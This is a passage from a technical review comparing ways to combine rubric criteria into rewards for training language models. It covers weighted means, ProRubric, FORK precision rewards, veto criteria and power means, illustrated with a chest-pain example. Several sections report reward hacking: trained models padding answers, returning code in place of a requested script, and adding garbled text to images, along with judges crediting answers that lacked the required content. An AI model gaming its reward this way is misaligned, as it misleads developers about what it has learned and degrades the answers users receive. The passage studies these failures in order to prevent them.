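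Scoring each group of criteria from 0 to 3 worked about as well as all-or-nothing credit, and so did a single overall score, so strict conjunction doesn't seem to be what helped. Under all the better rules, the judge never scores one small criterion alone. That reduces compensation, but it may also change how well the judge reads the answer, as in Gunjal and colleagues' comparison. With a single group of criteria, about two thirds of the rollout groups had identical rewards, so the model learned nothing from them.

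The revised weights test the advice to weight essential criteria more heavily. The researchers tripled the weight of critical criteria, removed formatting and duplicate criteria, and penalized needless tests, yet appropriateness didn't improve. But critical criteria made up only 13.5% of the total. If all the weights had been equal before, tripling would have given critical criteria about 38% of the positive weight, still less than the other criteria combined.

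Halving the length limit shortened answers by 42% but barely changed appropriateness, so the paper concludes that length isn't the cause. The evidence is fairly convincing, though the shorter answers were still more than twice as long as the untrained model's.

The researchers also tried a KL penalty, which lowers the training objective as the model moves away from its starting point. With a strong penalty (a coefficient of 0.04), the weighted mean scored 49.3 on appropriateness but only 28.4 on coverage, so the model had learned little. ProRubric's lead there was 4.3 points, just short of the 5-point threshold the researchers had set in advance. ProRubric with a coefficient of 0.01 may be the most attractive compromise in the study. It scored 48.0 on appropriateness and 30.5 on coverage, compared with 27.9 and 27.7 for the weighted mean.

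Ordinary fine-tuning on RubricHub's example answers raised appropriateness to 66.3, with about the same HealthBench coverage as ProRubric. Each example was the highest-scoring of six samples under the rubric, so choosing good answers with rubrics didn't hurt appropriateness the way reinforcement learning did. However, fine-tuning lowered the 8B model's score on GPQA-Diamond, the science test, by 12 points.

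### Medicine compared with other domains

The cross-domain comparison used 200 prompts from each domain and four general criteria, such as answering the main request first and including only material that helps. The table shows how this broader appropriateness score changed after training the 4B model, and how much reward the weighted mean gave for two edits before training.

| Domain | Change with weighted mean | Change with ProRubric | Reward for naming an item | Reward for adding unrequested substance |
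|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | −15.6 | +7.3 | +22.7 |
| Science | −11.2 | −3.7 | −0.8 | +10.8 |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | −0.3 | +2.4 | +17.9 |
| Writing | +16.0 | +24.3 | +1.3 | +18.9 |

Both edits raise the reward most in medicine, which also declines the most. But adding substance raises the reward almost as much in writing, which improves, and the paper doesn't explain why. The editing test is therefore better at finding an incentive than at predicting how it will affect the answers.

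In science, changing only the aggregation rule helped little. Grouping the original criteria or scoring them all together recovered at most 3.2 points, while ProRubric recovered 7.5. Rewriting the criteria individually but still adding up their scores also helped little, so the combination of grouping and rewriting seems to matter. It is also less clear that the science answers got worse. DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the trained model's answer in 262 of 300 blind pairs, while GPT-5.6-luna chose the untrained model's answer in 90% of the pairs where it picked a winner.

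ProRubric had the best average over seven benchmarks, at 46.9 compared with 45.6 for the weighted mean. It did slightly worse on ResearchQA, where a good answer covers many points.

### Are the rubrics missing penalties?

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, an earlier paper from Scale AI, also found that rubric training can raise scores while making answers worse, but attributed this to the criteria. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on RubricHub prompts and first examined the training judge's mistakes. When GPT-4o-mini judged medical answers, three stronger models unanimously rejected 39% of the newly earned credit early in training and 65% later. When GPT-OSS-120B was the judge, they rejected only 15% to 21%.

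A stronger judge didn't solve the problem. In the medical run that used one, evaluators who saw the rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, while those who didn't see it preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. On scales from 1 to 7, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness.

The paper's explanation is that listing what an answer should contain is much easier than listing all the ways it can go wrong. The researchers sorted 12,956 criteria into presence criteria, which reward an answer for containing something, and absence criteria, which ask it to avoid errors or unwanted content. (An absence criterion can have a positive weight, for example if it awards points for making no false statements.) Presence criteria carried 90.2% of the weight and absence criteria 8.6%. After training, the model met 60.4%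 of the criteria asking for safety disclaimers, up from 25.6%, but 53.0% of the criteria about things to avoid, down from 59.4%. The paper calls this evidence correlational.

These explanations suggest different repairs. If rubrics lack penalties, adding the missing criteria should help even under a sum. If the sum is at fault, replacing it should help even with the same criteria. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tried both by adding a criterion that asked the model to answer the question, stay in scope and suit the user. These are the resulting appropriateness scores for the 4B model:

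| Aggregation rule | Original criteria | One criterion added |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted mean | 26.0 | 34.2 |
| Implicit aggregation | 36.7 | 44.1 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 43.1 |

Each repair helps by itself, and their combined gain is nearly the sum of the separate gains. Both explanations therefore look partly right, though the comparison isn't entirely fair to either. The added criterion covers almost exactly what the physicians' criteria test, and it had a large share of the total weight, about a fifth on a rubric with four ProRubric groups. On the other side, ProRubric's failure clauses also add things to avoid, and an implicit judge can mark an answer down for faults outside the rubric.

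A cleaner experiment would vary the share of weight on absence criteria and, separately, the aggregation rule. In every condition, code would combine verdicts on individual criteria, and physicians would compare the final answers without seeing a rubric. Judging criteria individually would also avoid a likely weakness of ProRubric, whose groups are long compound criteria. In the Scale AI study, 36% of the training judges' errors were cases where the judge gave full credit to an answer that met only part of a compound criterion.

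### Paying for precision

*Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes the imbalance in terms of recall and precision. Recall is how much of the wanted content an answer includes, and precision is how much of its content is wanted and correct. A rubric made up mostly of presence criteria measures recall, so adding text can raise the reward and seldom lowers it.

They first tried to fix this while keeping the reward a sum, again training Qwen2.5-7B on RubricHub's medical prompts. With the standard reward, GPT-5.4 preferred the trained model to the untrained one only 3.1% of the time. Adding two general criteria, that every part of the answer be necessary and every claim correct, raised this to 4.3%. Increasing the weights of the absence criteria raised it to 8.5%. These results count against the idea that a few more penalties are enough. But the two added criteria may have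 had little weight in a long rubric, and if nearly every answer failed them because they were so strict, GRPO would have learned almost nothing from them.

Their remedy, called FORK, puts precision outside the sum:

1. Split the answer into units of about one sentence, leaving out greetings and headings.
2. Have a grader match each criterion to the units that help meet it. Each criterion has one point of credit, which its units share equally, so repeating a point divides the credit.
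3. Add up each unit's credit. The grader sets a threshold for the answer, and units that reach it count as necessary.
4. Have the grader check separately whether each unit is factually correct.
5. Calculate precision as the share of units that are both necessary and correct.
6. Combine precision and recall (the weighted share of criteria met) in the reward

$$r = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,\text{Prec}\cdot\text{Rec}}{\beta^2\,\text{Prec} + \text{Rec}} .$$

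With $\beta = 1$ this is the harmonic mean, which is low if either part is low. A larger $\beta$ gives recall more weight. Suppose S has ten units, five of them necessary and correct. Its precision is 5/10 and its recall is 8/12, so its reward with $\beta = 1$ is 0.57. If S adds ten more units to name the possible causes, and only one is necessary and correct, recall rises to 10/12 but precision falls to 6/20. The reward drops to 0.44, whereas the weighted mean would have risen.

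| Medical training reward | Recall | Precision | Preferred to untrained model | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 22.6 | 46.6 | – | 2,432 |
| Standard rubric reward | 35.7 | 25.5 | 3.1% | 9,195 |
| Overall preference | 27.5 | 47.5 | 65.4% | 3,584 |
| FORK, $\beta = 1$ | 32.5 | 53.2 | 68.0% | 3,533 |

In the third row, a grader compared each answer with one from the untrained model. This did almost as well as FORK on preference but lost more recall. With $\beta = 1.25$, FORK matched the standard reward's recall of 35.8 and had a precision of 49.0. On HealthBench, GPT-5.4 preferred the model trained with $\beta = 1$ to the untrained one 74.1% of the time, compared with 7.1% for the standard reward. In science, FORK raised the preference rate from 38.6% to 61.5%. In medicine, it raised success on absence criteria from 40.4% before training to 42.9%,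 while the standard reward lowered it to 37.2%.

When Ryu and colleagues used a simple average of precision and recall, recall fell to 26.2 because high precision made up for low recall. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) tries a simpler remedy for reward hacking, leaving out criteria at random during training.

FORK depends on a complete rubric in a new way, because a sentence that matches no criterion earns no credit. If the chest-pain rubric had left out warning signs, FORK would discourage the model from listing them. The training grader's judgments of necessity also correlated at only 0.53 with the majority view of three stronger models.

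FORK penalizes padding, but it does little to stop easy criteria from making up for a missed essential one, because recall is still a weighted mean. If every sentence in P and Q were necessary and correct, P would get 0.67 and Q would get 0.74, even though Q doesn't tell the user to go to hospital.

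## Criteria that override the rest

Grouping criteria and measuring precision both make it harder for high scores on some criteria to offset low scores on others, but with either method, an answer that gets the most important point wrong can still earn most of the reward. A veto criterion prevents this because failing it overrides the scores on all the other criteria.

### Failures that deserve a veto

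A veto makes sense when no other merit could make the answer acceptable. Danger is the clearest case, as when R recommends a harmful dose or Q leaves a possible heart attack untreated. Fabrication can also justify a veto. *V-Rubrics* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to answer questions about images and vetoes answers that fall into a listed trap, such as a common hallucination. Unusable text also qualifies, because the other criteria then mean little. Yu and colleagues give zero to answers that repeat themselves endlessly or mix languages.

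The last case is a known way of gaming the score. In *CARE*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) describe a user who asked for a sports broadcast script. The rubric required only that the output be a script, so the model in training returned Python code. Their system then added a veto on programming scripts for that prompt.

A criterion labelled essential acts as a veto only if the scoring formula makes it one. Gunjal and colleagues told the model that wrote their rubrics to label a criterion Essential if its "omission invalidates the response", but under their explicit sum, an answer that misses one loses only that criterion's points. Q misses the essential criterion C1 and still scores 0.58. Tian and colleagues use the same labels, including Pitfall, but a confirmed pitfall cancels the credit for the final answer and for every positive criterion.

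### Why a large penalty is different

Suppose a fault costs $D$ points and the positive criteria add up to $W^+$. An answer with the fault can still earn up to $W^+ - D$, while a harmless but useless answer gets 0. So the fault always puts an answer below every clean one only if

$$D > W^+ .$$

On the chest-pain rubric, the penalty for the unsafe dose would have to exceed 12 points. In the HealthBench rubric for the woman who is afraid of needles, an answer that makes up clinical information loses 8 points out of 22. If it meets all four positive criteria, it still scores 14/22, or 0.64.

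The required penalty grows with the rubric. Like a very large weight, a very large penalty leaves little difference between the other answers' advantages. With a 60-point penalty for the unsafe dose on the chest-pain rubric, R would get an advantage of −1.73, and P, Q and S would get 0.54, 0.58 and 0.62. If R's reward were set to zero instead, P, Q and S would get 0.24, 0.56 and 0.88.

When the total score is clipped at zero, as in the standard reward in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, any penalty of at least $W^+$ acts as a veto. With a smaller penalty, an answer can still get a positive reward by meeting enough other criteria.

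### Multiplying the reward by zero

The simplest design multiplies the reward by a yes/no verdict for each veto. Let $V$ be the set of veto criteria, and let $q_j$ be 1 if the answer passes veto $j$ and 0 if it fails. With $R$ as the weighted mean, the new reward is

$$R_{\text{veto}} = R \prod_{j \in V} q_j .$$

In the chest-pain example, we can make both C1 (seek emergency care) and C6 (unsafe dose) vetoes.

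| | P | Q | R | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted mean | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| With two vetoes | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Advantage in GRPO | 0.70 | −0.98 | −0.98 | 1.26 |

The rule ranks S first, P second, and the two unacceptable answers tied for last, a ranking that the weights could not easily produce. The tie is debatable, since one answer omits vital advice and the other gives dangerous advice, but the rule can't rank one above the other.

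The veto also changes how training affects each criterion. The advantages of the answers that meet C1 sum to 0.98, compared with 0.30 under the plain weighted mean. The total for recommending the unsafe dose falls from +0.90 to −0.98. However, the total for naming causes becomes −1.96, because only Q and R name them, and the total for listing warning signs becomes −0.70. Training on this group discourages useful explanation because it happened to appear in bad answers. The effect should shrink once the model produces answers that both explain the causes and send the user to hospital.

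Li and colleagues use this formula with a plain mean instead of the weighted one. They attribute similar rewards to earlier papers, including Huang and colleagues' *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (2025). In CARE the veto criteria also count in the mean, so avoiding a fault earns a little credit. With five ordinary criteria and one veto, an answer that passes the veto but meets none of the ordinary criteria gets 1/6.

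### What happened when CARE dropped the veto

CARE adds vetoes during training. GPT-4.1 first writes a good reference answer for each of 9,000 prompts. At each training step, the judge compares the highest-scoring answer in the group with the reference and checks whether the answer gamed any criteria. If it did, the judge rewrites the criterion or adds a veto against the trick. Otherwise, the judge looks for a real difference in quality between the two answers and uses it to sharpen the rubric.

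The researchers tested the repair step on its own, with and without vetoes, using Qwen2.5-7B-Base. Without vetoes, the new constraints counted in the average like any other criterion. The table shows three tests of how well the trained model follows instructions and answers difficult requests.

| Training reward | Arena-Hard 2.0 | InfoBench | FollowBench (hard satisfaction rate) |
|---|---|---|---|
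| Fixed rubric | 2.0 | 81.2 | 62.8 |
| Repairs, new constraints averaged in | 3.4 | 80.8 | 63.4 |
| Repairs, new constraints as vetoes | 5.3 | 82.9 | 64.4 |
| Repairs with vetoes, no reference answer | 4.4 | 77.4 | 59.3 |

Turning the constraints into vetoes added 1.0 to 2.1 points on each test. That gain is modest, and the table has no error bars. The comparison also doesn't fully isolate the effect of the vetoes, because each run generates constraints from its own best answers, so the two models probably trained on somewhat different rubrics by the end.

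The last row may be more important for anyone considering a veto. Without a reference answer, the judge had to spot gaming from its own knowledge, and strong models agreed with its decisions only 65.3% of the time, compared with 95.2% when it had the reference. For human reviewers, the figures were 67.1% and 99.1%. On InfoBench and FollowBench, the model trained with these unreliable repairs did worse than the one trained on the original rubric without repairs. The researchers warn that a veto amplifies a badly specified constraint.

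### Setting one dimension to its lowest value

A milder design confines the veto to one part of the rubric. *OG-Rank* (Singh, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to rank possible medical orders for clinicians. A judge scores each output from −3 to 3 on five dimensions, and the reward is the weighted sum of these scores. The weights are 3 for the decision, 2 for safety, and 1.5 each for clinical validity, specificity and format. If the output fails a veto check, such as one for a catastrophic safety error, the score for the dimension containing that check drops to −3.

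An output that fails the safety veto but is perfect otherwise gets

$$2 \times (-3) + 7.5 \times 3 = 16.5,$$

where the maximum is 28.5. A perfectly safe output needs to meet about 73% of the weighted checks on the other four dimensions just to match it. So this veto stops other safety checks from making up for the catastrophic error, but it still lets good formatting and specificity do so. Singh and colleagues' main results compare whole models, and therefore don't show how much the vetoes contributed.

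Loye and colleagues have a similar rule for agents that use tools. Their rubric has four dimensions: tool choice, tool arguments, the safety of the final response, and helpfulness. Breaking a strict criterion gives its whole dimension a penalty score. If we take that score to be −1, the bottom of their scale, we can calculate the total score of an agent that is perfect on every other dimension. This total depends on the type of task, because each type has its own weights.

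| Type of task | Strict failure in choice of tools | In tool arguments | In the response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | 0.00 | 0.83 | 0.17 |
| Sensitive request | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| Ordinary request | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.78 |

The maximum is 1, so a strict failure can lower the score by between about a sixth of a point and a full point. But these failures will often occur together. An agent that passes a password to a tool during a harmful task has also called a tool it shouldn't have called, so it would probably lose points on both dimensions.

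Their experiments varied the weights and removed whole dimensions, but did not switch off the strict criteria on their own. Removing the response dimension lowered the safety score by 12 points to 72.1%, so the dimension matters, but this result doesn't show whether its strict criteria contributed to the drop.

The chest-pain answers show how much this design depends on the weights. Suppose the rubric has three equally weighted dimensions, each scored from 0 to 1: urgent and safe advice, explanation, and tone. An answer that misses C1 or recommends the dose gets zero for advice. P, Q and R then all score 0.67, because P loses all the marks only for explanation, and Q and R only for advice. S scores 0.78 because it also lists the warning signs.

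### Counting failures among essential criteria

Verdicts with partial credit need a rule for answers that almost pass. Yu and colleagues label each criterion essential or additional, and score it from 0 to 1. They set the whole reward to zero if

- any essential criterion scores below 0.5, or
- at least two essential criteria score 0.5 or more but less than 1.

Otherwise, the answer keeps its weighted sum. An answer can therefore be slightly wrong on one essential point, but not on two. A separate check sets the reward to zero if the format is broken.

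That seems reasonable for their rubrics, which average a little over three criteria in the data used to train their judge, but it could be severe in a long rubric. Suppose an answer has an independent 10% chance of getting only partial credit on each essential criterion, and never fails one outright. The rule gives it zero 1% of the time with two essential criteria and 26% of the time with ten.

Whether an answer is vetoed can also depend on the other answers in its rollout group, because the method stretches each criterion's scores within the group, as described earlier, before applying the rule. Suppose the pass mark is 0.5 and three answers score 0, 0.4 and 0.6 on an essential criterion. Stretching changes these scores to 0, 0.67 and 1, so the answer that originally scored 0.4 now passes. Scores of 0.4, 0.6 and 1 become 0, 0.33 and 1, so the answer that originally scored 0.6 now fails.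 This can happen when code returns finer scores, but not when the judge gives only 0, 0.5 or 1, because stretching then leaves the scores on the same side of the pass mark. Applying the veto to the original scores would avoid the problem.

Models trained with the full method scored 0.8 to 1.7 points higher, on average over 15 benchmarks, than those trained with ordinary verifiable rewards. But the two methods differ in many ways, and the main experiments don't test the veto alone. *V-Rubrics* doesn't test its veto alone either, since its ablation compares ways of assigning credit to parts of an answer.

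### Cancelling only the gains

With most vetoes, an answer that avoids the fault still earns more reward than one that commits it, so a model might learn to satisfy the fault detector instead of doing the task. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (Ban, Hsu et al., 2026) describes a one-sided veto designed to prevent this.

Their main reward comes from a network trained on about five million human votes between pairs of images. They normalize it so that zero is the batch average. They then add normalized scores from two checklists, one for whether the image contains what the user asked for and one for unwanted additions. After a first training run, they examined 205 failures and found two recurring exploits. The model added unrequested, garbled writing, and it drifted toward photorealism even when the user wanted another style.

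For a second run, they added detectors for both faults. If $z$ is the normalized preference score and $v$ is 1 when a detector fires, the preference score becomes

$$\bar z = z - v \max(z, 0).$$

A faulty image with a score of 1.5 drops to 0, while one with −0.8 stays at −0.8. A clean image keeps its score, with no bonus. The checklist scores don't change, so a faulty image can still have a positive total.

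The researchers compared this with adding the detectors' verdicts to the reward as an ordinary extra term. The table shows how often the trained model beat the untrained one, according to Gemini-3.5-Flash. The columns are for two preference models, the researchers' own and the public PickScore.

| Use of the detectors in training | Own preference model | PickScore |
|---|---|---|
| No detectors | 64.2% | 58.1% |
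| Added to the reward | 52.6% | 41.9% |
| One-sided veto | 63.5% | 57.1% |
| One-sided veto, applied to every prompt | 55.9% | 57.0% |

The veto did much better than the additive term, including when GPT-5.4 judged the same models. But it didn't beat leaving the detectors out. It seems to have changed which comparisons the model won more than how many. Clean text accounted for 9% of the wins with the veto and 3% without it. Averaging the parameters of the models trained with and without the veto gave the best results, 66.0% and 62.6%. These are all single training runs, so small differences may be due to chance.

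The last row shows the effect of applying a veto where it doesn't belong. Photorealism, a virtue in a photograph, is a fault in a cartoon, so Ban and colleagues had a language model decide in advance which faults could apply to each prompt. Without that step, the model trained on their own preference scores lost 7.6 points with Gemini as judge. With PickScore, the difference was negligible with Gemini as judge but 3.3 points with GPT-5.4.

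A one-sided veto works better against gaming than against dangerous answers. If the four chest-pain answers are the whole batch and we score only the positive criteria, the normalized scores are −0.99 for P, −0.55 for Q, 1.65 for R and −0.11 for S. The veto lowers R to zero, but R still ranks first because the other three scores are negative. A dangerous answer should rank below a safe but mediocre one, and cancelling its positive score doesn't guarantee that.

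### Putting a ceiling on the score

One more option is to cap an answer's reward at some value $c$ if it fails a veto:

$$R_{\text{cap}} = \min(R, c).$$

With a ceiling of 0.3, Q and R both get 0.3, while P keeps 0.50 and S keeps 0.67. The advantages are 0.38 for P, 1.47 for S and −0.92 for Q and R. A faulty answer that would have scored 0.1 without the ceiling keeps that score, so its reward is still lower than Q's.

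A clean answer is sure to beat a capped one only if it scores above the ceiling. An answer that just tells the user to go to hospital, without a kind tone, gets 5/12, or 0.42, so a ceiling of 0.5 would let Q beat it. The developer therefore needs to set the ceiling below the lowest score that an acceptable answer is likely to get, which varies by prompt.

### False alarms and missed faults

A judge's mistake on an ordinary criterion usually costs an answer a few points. On a veto, it can cost the entire reward. If each of $k$ vetoes wrongly fires on a good answer with probability $e$, and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one does so is

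$$1 - (1-e)^k .$$

| Error rate per veto | 1 veto | 2 vetoes | 5 vetoes | 10 vetoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 2% | 5% | 10% |
| 3% | 3% | 6% | 14% | 26% |
| 5% | 5% | 10% | 23% | 40% |

If five vetoes each wrongly reject 3% of good answers, and their errors are independent, about one good answer in seven gets zero. In a group of eight good answers, there is a 70% chance that at least one gets zero. If the errors tend to occur on the same answers, for instance because the judge dislikes a certain style, fewer answers are affected. But then the errors are systematic, and training will teach the model to avoid that style.

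In the chest-pain group, a false alarm on S leaves P as the only answer with any reward. P gets an advantage of 1.73 and the others get −0.58 each, so training discourages S, the best answer, as much as the one with the dangerous dose.

A veto can also make the opposite mistake and let a fault through, which may be more common when it requires the answer to contain something. *MetaRubric* (2026) tested this on 1,000 answers that a judge had credited during training. GPT-5.5 removed everything that met a particular criterion and left generic statements in place. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit for the criterion 82.0% of the time, and GPT-5.4-mini 69.8%. Some of the edits may have left traces of the required content, but the rates are still worrying.

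If a judge made this mistake on C1 at the lower rate, an answer like Q with a vague line about taking chest pain seriously would pass the veto 69.8% of the time. Whenever it passed, it would also get the 5 points for C1, for a full score of 1. Its average reward would be about 0.70, higher than the 0.67 that S gets for sending the user to hospital. A veto therefore offers little protection against a fault that the judge usually misses.

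### When every answer fails

If a veto gives zero to every answer in a rollout group, the model learns nothing from that prompt, just as with a pass/fail reward on a hard problem.

A veto also gives no partial credit. An answer that tells the user to see a doctor today is much safer than one that recommends rest, but both fail a strict version of C1, so the model gets no signal that the first is better.

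One comparison in Loye and colleagues' study suggests that this can matter, although it wasn't designed to test vetoes. The baseline reward for harmful requests was 1 if the agent finished, refused and called no tools, and 0 otherwise. Qwen3-8B had an average risk score (lower is safer) of 24.2% after training with the baseline and 15.9% with the full rubric. For Qwen3-14B the scores were much closer, at 26.4% and 24.8%. A third model, GLM-4.7-Flash, broke down under the baseline with all three random seeds and scored zero on a test of ordinary tool use. The full rubric gave partial credit but also checked many more things, so we can't attribute the whole difference to partial credit.

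### Reducing the cost

The best-supported precaution is to check that each veto describes a real fault and applies to the prompt. Removing the reference answer made training worse in CARE, and removing the applicability check made it worse in Ban and colleagues' work. It also seems wise to use few vetoes, since each one adds another chance of a false alarm, but none of these papers compared different numbers of vetoes.

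Another precaution is to check criteria with code where possible. In Loye and colleagues' system, code checks every criterion except whether the agent refused, which a language model judges. The coded checks include whether the agent called a forbidden tool and whether its text matches the pattern of a password. The researchers also discard any generated rubric that refers to nonexistent tool parameters, which prevents some impossible requirements.

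Yu and colleagues tested code checks on 1,000 deliberately bad answers to questions about images. A language model extracted a value from each answer without seeing the correct one, and code compared the two. The code check reduced the share of answers written to fool the judge that received undeserved credit from 21.2%, when a language model judged alone, to 18.0%. For answers that reasoned about the problem but never stated a final answer, the rate fell from 15.1% to 11.5%. Accuracy on normal answers stayed at about 95%. Code therefore helps, but the extraction step can still fail. The study tested only the judge, not training with vetoes.

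A developer could also require two judgments to agree before a veto takes effect. If each has a 3% false-alarm rate and their errors are independent, both raise a false alarm only 0.09% of the time. With five vetoes, about 0.4% of good answers would then get zero, down from 14%. The veto would also miss more faults, since two judgments that each catch 90% of faults would both catch only 81%. Asking the same judge twice would help less, because it would probably repeat many of its mistakes. Ban and colleagues do something similar for photorealism, comparing each image with one from the untrained model in both orders, but they don't report the effect of repeating the comparison.

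To avoid groups with no signal, the developer could multiply a failed answer's reward by 0.1 instead of zero. This hardly changes the chest-pain advantages, which become 0.66, −0.99, −0.96 and 1.29. But when every answer fails, the veto has no effect. Suppose none of four answers mentions emergency care, and they earn 1, 3, 5 and 7 points for tone and explanation. GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels the factor of 0.1, so the advantages are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Training strongly reinforces the last answer, which is as good as Q and just as unsafe. Partial credit for steps toward emergency care would be more useful, because it would reward progress on the criterion that caused the veto.

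Finally, a veto could start later in training, once the model passes it often enough for most groups to contain both passes and failures. By then, however, the model may have learned bad habits. CARE adds vetoes as it detects new tricks, but its experiments don't compare this with using the same vetoes from the start. The low multiplier, the second judgment and the late start are all plausible remedies, but these studies don't test them.

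## Rules between a sum and a veto

Several rules fall between the weighted mean, which lets high scores on some criteria fully offset low scores on others, and the veto, which lets nothing offset the failure it covers. Some make a score harder to offset as it gets worse, and others count one criterion only when another is met.

### The power mean

The power mean covers the range with a single setting, $p$. For scores $x_k$ between 0 and 1 and positive weights $w_k$, it is

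$$M_p = \left( \frac{\sum_k w_k x_k^{\,p}}{\sum_k w_k} \right)^{1/p}.$$

With $p = 1$, the power mean is the weighted mean. As $p$ approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, which raises each score to the power of its share of the weight and multiplies the results. With $p = -1$, it is the harmonic mean, which FORK uses to combine precision and recall. As $p$ falls toward $-\infty$, it approaches the minimum, where only the worst score counts and the weights no longer matter.

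The table uses three equally weighted scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1. Its last two columns give the gradient, which is how fast the mean rises as one score rises.

| Rule | $p$ | Mean | Gradient for each 0.9 | Gradient for the 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 1 | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Geometric mean | 0 | 0.43 | 0.16 | 1.44 |
| Harmonic mean | −1 | 0.25 | 0.02 | 2.01 |
| Minimum | −∞ | 0.10 | 0 | 1 |

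When an answer scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 on three criteria, a small increase in the 0.1 raises the geometric mean 9 times as much as the same increase in a 0.9, and the harmonic mean 81 times as much. GRPO compares whole answers, but the effect is similar. If one answer raises the 0.1 to 0.2 and another raises a 0.9 to 1, both have an arithmetic mean of 0.67, but their geometric means are 0.55 and 0.45.

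A score of zero makes the geometric mean zero whatever the other scores are, so scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0 tie with three zeros. A developer can replace zeros with a small floor, but the floor becomes a hidden setting. In this example, a floor of 0.01 gives 0.9, 0.9 and 0 a mean of 0.20, and a floor of 0.001 gives 0.09.

Power means also work poorly with yes/no verdicts. The geometric mean of such verdicts is 1 if the answer meets every criterion and 0 otherwise. If $p$ is positive, $M_p$ is the weighted share of criteria met, raised to the power $1/p$, so it ranks answers exactly as the weighted mean does. A power mean therefore needs graded scores, or scores for groups of criteria.

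We can score the chest-pain answers using the same three groups as in the ProRubric example, but give partial credit within each. Avoiding the unsafe dose earns 4 of the 9 points for advice.

| | P | Q | R | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent and safe advice (weight 9) | 1 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 1 |
| Explanation (weight 6) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Tone (weight 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Arithmetic mean | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
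| Geometric mean | 0 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Harmonic mean | 0 | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.57 |
| Minimum | 0 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.33 |

This result is worse than the sum's. R, which gives a dangerous dose, now has the highest score alone, and because P explains nothing, it gets no credit for sending the user to hospital. A power mean rewards balance, but these answers differ in whether they get the most important things right. It suits cases where an answer needs every dimension.

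### How the Human Development Index changed its mean

The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) faced the same choice with its Human Development Index, which combines a country's scores for health, education and income. The index used an arithmetic mean until 2010, when UNDP switched to a geometric one. UNDP's *Training Material for Producing National Human Development Reports* (2015) explains that the old formula treated the three dimensions as perfect substitutes. Scores of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 have the same arithmetic mean as three scores of 0.5, but their geometric mean is only 0.36. The change moderately affected countries' rankings.

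In 2010 UNDP set the bottom of the income scale at $163, the lowest income per person any country had recorded in recent history. A country at that level would have scored zero overall, however healthy its people. UNDP lowered the minimum to $100 the next year.

The main objection came from the economist Martin Ravallion. *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index* (Ravallion, 2011) points out that any such index implies an exchange rate between its parts. He calculated how much extra income would make up for losing one year of life expectancy. In Zimbabwe, the poorest country, the amount was $0.51 per person per year, and in the richest countries it was about $9,000. A policy that raised Zimbabwe's average income by 52 cents and shortened lives by a year would therefore have counted as progress. The switch to the geometric mean lowered the implied value of longevity in all but eight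 of 169 countries. According to the abstract of *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index* (Ravallion, 2012), the new index also valued extra schooling at many times its economic return.

This follows from the gradients above. When the income score is very low, a small gain in it can offset a large loss in another score. (The HDI also uses the logarithm of income, which already made a dollar count for more in poor countries.) The same can happen in a rubric. If advice and tone have equal weight, an answer with 0.5 for advice and 0.2 for tone has a higher geometric mean than one with 0.9 and 0.1, so a small gain in tone can outweigh the loss of almost half the advice score.

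Other critics complained that the new formula made Africa look worse than it should. Rodríguez (2010), in *What the New HDI tells us about Africa*, replied for UNDP's Human Development Report Office that the method should be judged on its soundness, whichever region it favored. NYU DRI's *Human Development Index Debate Round 2* (2010) then applied both means to the same data and found that the geometric mean considerably lowered the scores of countries with low HDIs, which are disproportionately in sub-Saharan Africa.

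Zambrano (2017), in *The 'Troubling Tradeoffs' Paradox and a Resolution*, found that Ravallion's preferred alternative gives more sensible trade-offs than the HDI but less sensible rankings. Someone designing a rubric reward should probably check both, by calculating how much of one criterion can be traded for another under the rule and by using it to rank some realistic answers.

In 2014 UNDP returned to an arithmetic mean inside the education score, which combines adults' years of schooling with the years children can expect. It kept the geometric mean across the three dimensions. A rubric could likewise add related criteria within each dimension and use a geometric mean only across dimensions.

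### Criteria that depend on other criteria

A power mean treats all its inputs alike, but some criteria make sense only if another one holds. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* gives the example of an answer that concludes low potassium is unlikely to be causing a patient's symptoms. That conclusion deserves little credit unless the answer also explains that the patient's potassium reading is normal, but a sum credits it either way.

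The paper's method, GEAR, works like this:

1. Before training, a language model reads the prompt and the rubric and draws a graph. An arrow runs from a parent criterion to each child criterion that depends on it, and the arrows never form a loop. The model sees no answers, so every answer to the prompt gets the same graph.
2. Each arrow has a type, which fixes how much of the child's score survives if the parent fails. This retention factor $\lambda$ is 0.6 for a weak prerequisite, 0.2 for a strong one and 0 for an activation condition, which decides whether the child applies at all.
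3. During training, the judge scores each criterion separately, giving a local score $p_i$ between 0 and 1. GEAR treats it as the probability that the criterion holds.
4. Code works through the graph from parents to children and reduces each child's score according to how well its parents did.

A criterion without parents keeps its local score. Otherwise the adjusted score is

$$\hat q_i = p_i \prod_{j \in \text{Pa}(i)} \big( \hat q_j + (1 - \hat q_j)\lambda_{ji} \big),$$

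where $\text{Pa}(i)$ is the set of parents of criterion $i$. If a parent certainly holds, its factor is 1 and the child loses nothing. If it certainly fails, the factor is $\lambda_{ji}$. The reward is then the usual weighted mean, with the adjusted scores $\hat q_i$ in place of the judge's verdicts.

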